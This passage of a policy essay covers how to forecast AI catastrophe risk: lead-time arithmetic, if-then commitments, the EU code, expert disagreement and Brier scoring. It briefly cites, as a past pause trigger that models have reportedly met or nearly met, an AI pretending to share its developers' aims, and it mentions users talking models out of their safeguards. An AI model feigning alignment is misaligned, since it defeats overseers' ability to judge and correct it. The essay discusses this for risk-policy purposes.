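A forecast can hide a danger that arrives just after its end date. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) partly addresses this problem. Companies can voluntarily use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Independent experts, including Bengio, led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security.

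A company that signs the code sorts each major risk into tiers defined by measurable abilities. At least one tier must be one that none of its models has reached. The company then estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far. It can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its reasons, assumptions and uncertainties.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) has blanks for a company to enter its probability of passing the current tier within some number of months, and its 10th, 50th and 90th percentile estimates of when that will happen. For example, a company might enter a 30% chance within 12 months, a 10% chance within 6, a 50% chance within 18 and a 90% chance within 48. "Probably not this year" would be a true summary of that entry, but it would leave out that the company saw an even chance of passing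 the tier within 18 months.

Under the code, a company can give a range of dates without a probability, and it has to forecast only what its own models will be able to do, not how much harm they will cause. The EU's AI Office receives the full document, but the public may get only a summary. Even so, the code calls for more than Anthropic provided in November 2026, when it declared its research threshold met without publishing dates or probabilities.

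### Assumptions and indicators

ICD 203 requires analysts to state any assumption their argument depends on and explain what would follow if it proved wrong. Where appropriate, they should also name indicators that would change their judgment.

The EU's code has a similar rule for companies. When a company explains to the AI Office why a model's risks are acceptable, it must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

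Good indicators are specific and appear before the danger does. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, proposed six future abilities that might justify preparation and commitments in advance. Such a list does little good if nobody has decided what to do when an AI gains one of the abilities. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* lists triggers for a pause that people might have written in 2020, such as an AI that pretends to share its developers' aims, and argues that models have since met or nearly met all of them. Because these triggers were chosen in hindsight, they don't show what anyone would have promised in 2020. But the White House council did name milestones in 2016, and officials had no agreed response when AI reached two of the three kinds.

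### The lead-time rule

If preparing for a danger takes L years, and F(t) is the chance that the danger arrives within t years, people who start today have a chance F(L) of being caught unprepared. If they wait d years before starting, the chance rises to F(L + d).

A reassurance about the next W years is only about F(W). When W is shorter than L, the figure that people need has two parts:

F(L) = F(W) + the chance that the danger arrives between year W and year L

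The reassurance covers only the first part. F(W) can be close to zero while F(L) is almost anything, so a risk that is "not imminent" may still arrive before lengthy preparations are finished.

In the illustrative table below, preparation takes eight years. Two forecasters agree that the chance of a disaster within three years is 1%. One expects the yearly chance to stay the same, and the other expects it to double every two years.

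| Illustrative forecast | Within 3 years | Within 8 years (start now) | Within 11 years (wait 3 years, then start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant yearly chance | 1% | 3% | 4% |
| Yearly chance doubles every two years | 1% | 8% | 22% |

Both forecasters could agree that disaster is 99% certain not to happen within three years. But waiting three years to start adds about one percentage point to the risk of being unprepared if the first forecaster is right, and fourteen points if the second is.

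F(L) measures how exposed people are even if they start preparing at once. If it is already high, they need something quicker, even if cruder, alongside a long programme of preparation. The difference between F(L + d) and F(L) measures how much a delay of d adds to their exposure. An official needs both figures, so experts should work out the lead time first and choose the period of their forecast to match.

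The best counterargument is that research can shorten L. If three years of research would cut an eight-year job to five, someone who waited for it would finish at the same time as someone who started now, and would probably waste less money. But somebody has to do the research during those three years, so the argument supports a low-cost start rather than doing nothing.

Nobody knows L for the hardest problems in AI safety, such as stopping people from talking a model out of its safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment primer *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) warned that a solution was not guaranteed by any particular date. It also sketched a timetable for regulation in which companies would test voluntary rules for a year or two and, after "two or so years" at the earliest, lawmakers could build on the ones that worked. On that estimate, an assurance in 2024 that a risk would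 not arrive within a year would have given a government no reason to put off work on regulation.

### Commitments that wait for a trigger

The Carnegie Endowment's primer was mainly about if-then commitments, a way to prepare without first agreeing on when a risk will arrive. A developer promises that if a model has a certain dangerous ability, it will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks are largely built on this idea.

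In the primer's main example, the trigger is a model that can advise someone on making and releasing a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon well enough to give them a substantial chance of success. A note suggests this could mean giving a college-educated person with perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, a chance of success above 10%. That is far more precise than "a threat to humankind". Once a model reached the trigger, its developer would have to ensure that determined users could not get such advice from it and that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it.

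Such a commitment can appeal to people who disagree about timing, because those who think the danger is close expect it to produce strong safeguards soon, while those who think the danger is decades away expect it to require little more than regular testing. Governments could use the same method. Transformer's *What would evidence-based AI policy* describes a proposal for a blueprint that matches possible future conditions, such as a particular model ability or a demonstrated harm, with policy responses.

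The lead-time rule still applies, because a trigger has to go off early enough for people to put the safeguards in place. Suppose that models become dangerous when they can do tasks that take a person a month, and that the safeguard takes a year to build. At the pace METR measured in 2026, the length of task that models can handle doubles about every sixteen weeks, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year. The trigger would therefore have to be set at about a tenth of a month's work, or two working days, for the safeguard to be ready in time.

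The primer acknowledged other weaknesses in if-then commitments. Tests can miss an ability that a model has, some harms build up through many small incidents with no obvious trigger, and responsible companies may hold back while others race ahead. The primer therefore allowed early voluntary commitments to include an escape clause, letting a company stop complying if a rival without such rules was close to building a more capable model. The clause is understandable, but it could take effect just when the commitment matters most.

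Existing commitments are also too vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks and found that the wording often made it difficult to tell whether a company had kept its promises. A company could score 54%, three times the median, just by adopting the best practice of its peers on every point.

### Recording disagreement

A panel that publishes only one agreed sentence hides how much its members disagreed. Suppose, for illustration, that sixteen of seventeen experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and one puts it at 10%. The median is 0.1%, but the average is about 0.7%, seven times as high. Readers can't judge whether to take the outlier seriously if they don't know it exists.

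Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest asking each author to write down an estimate before the group discussion. Groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and they can stick too closely to figures from earlier editions. Written estimates would have exposed the disagreement behind Sherman Kent's "serious possibility" before the board published the phrase.

A report that gives only the median expert forecast leaves out how much experts disagree and how uncertain each one is. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) collected dated forecasts from experts on many questions about AI. About half of the total variation came from differences between experts, and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

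### Scoring and review

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed a way to grade probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), after weather forecasters had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts. To calculate the score, you subtract the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) from the forecast probability, square the result, and average over all the forecasts (University of Virginia Library, *A Brief on Brier Scores*). A perfect score is 0, the worst is 1, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

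The British government's 2023 forecast on automated hacking, which amounted to about 30% by the end of 2025, makes a good example. Suppose, for illustration, that the government had also given 40% for the end of 2026, and that a more complacent forecaster had given 2% and 4%. On the weaker reading of the forecast, the event came in 2026, so the scores are:

Government: (0.30² + (0.40 − 1)²) ÷ 2 = 0.225

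Complacent forecaster: (0.02² + (0.04 − 1)²) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.461

On New Year's Day 2026, the complacent forecaster would have been well ahead, with a score of 0.0004 against 0.09, but was behind at the second date. Two forecasts are too few to prove much, especially when both are about the same event, but they show why authors should give more than one date.

The score also rewards honesty. If you believe the chance is p but announce q, your expected score is

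p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

which is lowest when q equals p. A forecaster therefore can't expect to gain by sounding calmer or more worried than they really are.

The Brier score is almost useless for judging forecasts of extinction. If one panel puts the chance by 2030 at 1%, another puts it at 0.1%, and nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores look nearly perfect, and nobody can tell from them which panel had the better judgment. Scoring forecasts of the warning indicators makes more sense, because those indicators are more common and people survive them.

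Many experts won't like being scored, as the reluctance of Yudkowsky's conference panel suggests. Scientists who volunteer for a panel have little to gain from a public grade, and organisers who insist on one may attract only the boldest. Organisers can reduce this problem by publishing individual estimates without names and scoring the group as a whole. The experts who answered Murphy and colleagues show that people will make dated forecasts under the right conditions. Their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. AI solved one in 2026. Their score is a respectable 0.16, though it doesn't reflect that the event came fourteen years before the deadline.

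Forecasts also need regular review. Companies that sign the EU's code review their frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner if a serious incident or a change in a model's abilities warrants it. Each new version includes a log of what changed and why. When a company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must also leave a safety margin that accounts for how accurate similar assessments have been. A company that has repeatedly underestimated its models should therefore leave a wider margin.

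Rules for review depend on staff having time to follow them. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting warned that AI Office staff were so busy with urgent deadlines that it was "nobody's job" to watch the frontier of AI development. They recommended a dedicated foresight unit.

### The 2016 sentence, rewritten

The Stanford panel could have met this standard with what people knew in September 2016. Suppose it had started from Müller and Bostrom's survey, with its even chance of human-level AI by 2040, and cut the figure to 30% to allow for the enthusiasts among the respondents, with 10% by 2030. Suppose it had also put the chance that human-level AI would lead to a catastrophe at 10%. These numbers are illustrative, as are the results:

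By the end of 2030: 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

By the end of 2040: 0.30 × 0.10 = 3%

The summary could then have read as follows, with every number illustrative:

> We put the chance that AI kills at least half of humanity at about 1% by the end of 2030 and 3% by the end of 2040. Preparing could take ten to twenty years, so a low risk in the next few years is no reason to wait.

The rest could have gone in a short table beside it.

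| Part | What the panel could have written (all numbers illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Confidence | Low, because the evidence is limited and experts disagree |
| Assumptions | Only human-level AI could do this, and the catastrophe would follow soon after. We did not study weapons. If weaker systems could do it, our figures are too low |
| First indicator | One program does useful work in three of the eight areas we studied, without engineers rebuilding it for each: 20% by the end of 2025 |
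| Second indicator | A program pursues a goal for a week without new instructions: 10% by the end of 2025 |
| Third indicator | AI does a large share of the research behind its successors: 5% by the end of 2025 |
| Dissent | Members' estimates for 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 5% |
| Review | By the next panel in 2021, or within six months of any indicator. That panel should also publish scores for forecasts that have come due |

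The material for all three indicators was available in 2016, which reduces the risk of choosing them only because they later came true. The first two come from the panel's remarks about specialised systems and lasting goals, and the third comes from I. J. Good.

Many of the panel's members would probably have thought 1% absurdly high. If so, they should have published the figure they believed, even if it was one in a million. Readers could then have compared it with other experts' estimates and asked what justified the difference.

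The rewritten version is longer and less quotable than the original. Journalists would have ignored most of the table, so the lead time has to be in the summary, but the table would still have been useful to AI100's organisers. By 2023 a single chatbot could tutor pupils, answer medical questions and write stories, so the first indicator would have prompted a review. AI100's actual schedule had no panel reporting between 2021 and 2026.

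### False alarms and undated warnings

The panel was already worried about misplaced fear, and "About 1% by the end of 2030" would have made a frightening headline. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people react more strongly to a 10% chance of dying than to a 90% chance of surviving, and suggest giving both. The panel could have added that the same estimate meant about a 99% chance of no such catastrophe by then. Experiments with the climate panel's wording suggest that a number can also calm people.

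This objection is partly right. Needless alarm does harm, and so do safeguards against a danger that never arrives. But experts who worry about those harms can recommend cheap measures now and postpone expensive ones until an indicator appears. Those harms don't justify hiding an estimate that the experts believe. Authors also have to decide whether they would rather risk a false alarm or a missed danger. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that this choice affects which information authors emphasise, so authors should tell readers which choice they made.

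People who warn of danger should follow the same rules. Murphy and colleagues found that the vast majority of experts' forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about "imminent" superintelligence. The word "imminent" is as unclear in a warning as it is in a reassurance. Paul Christiano's three-year warning has an end date but still needs a probability. The AI 2027 forecasters have set a better example by grading their own work. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimated that events were moving at about 70–90% of the speed they had predicted. This estimate measures pace but doesn't test whether their probabilities were right.
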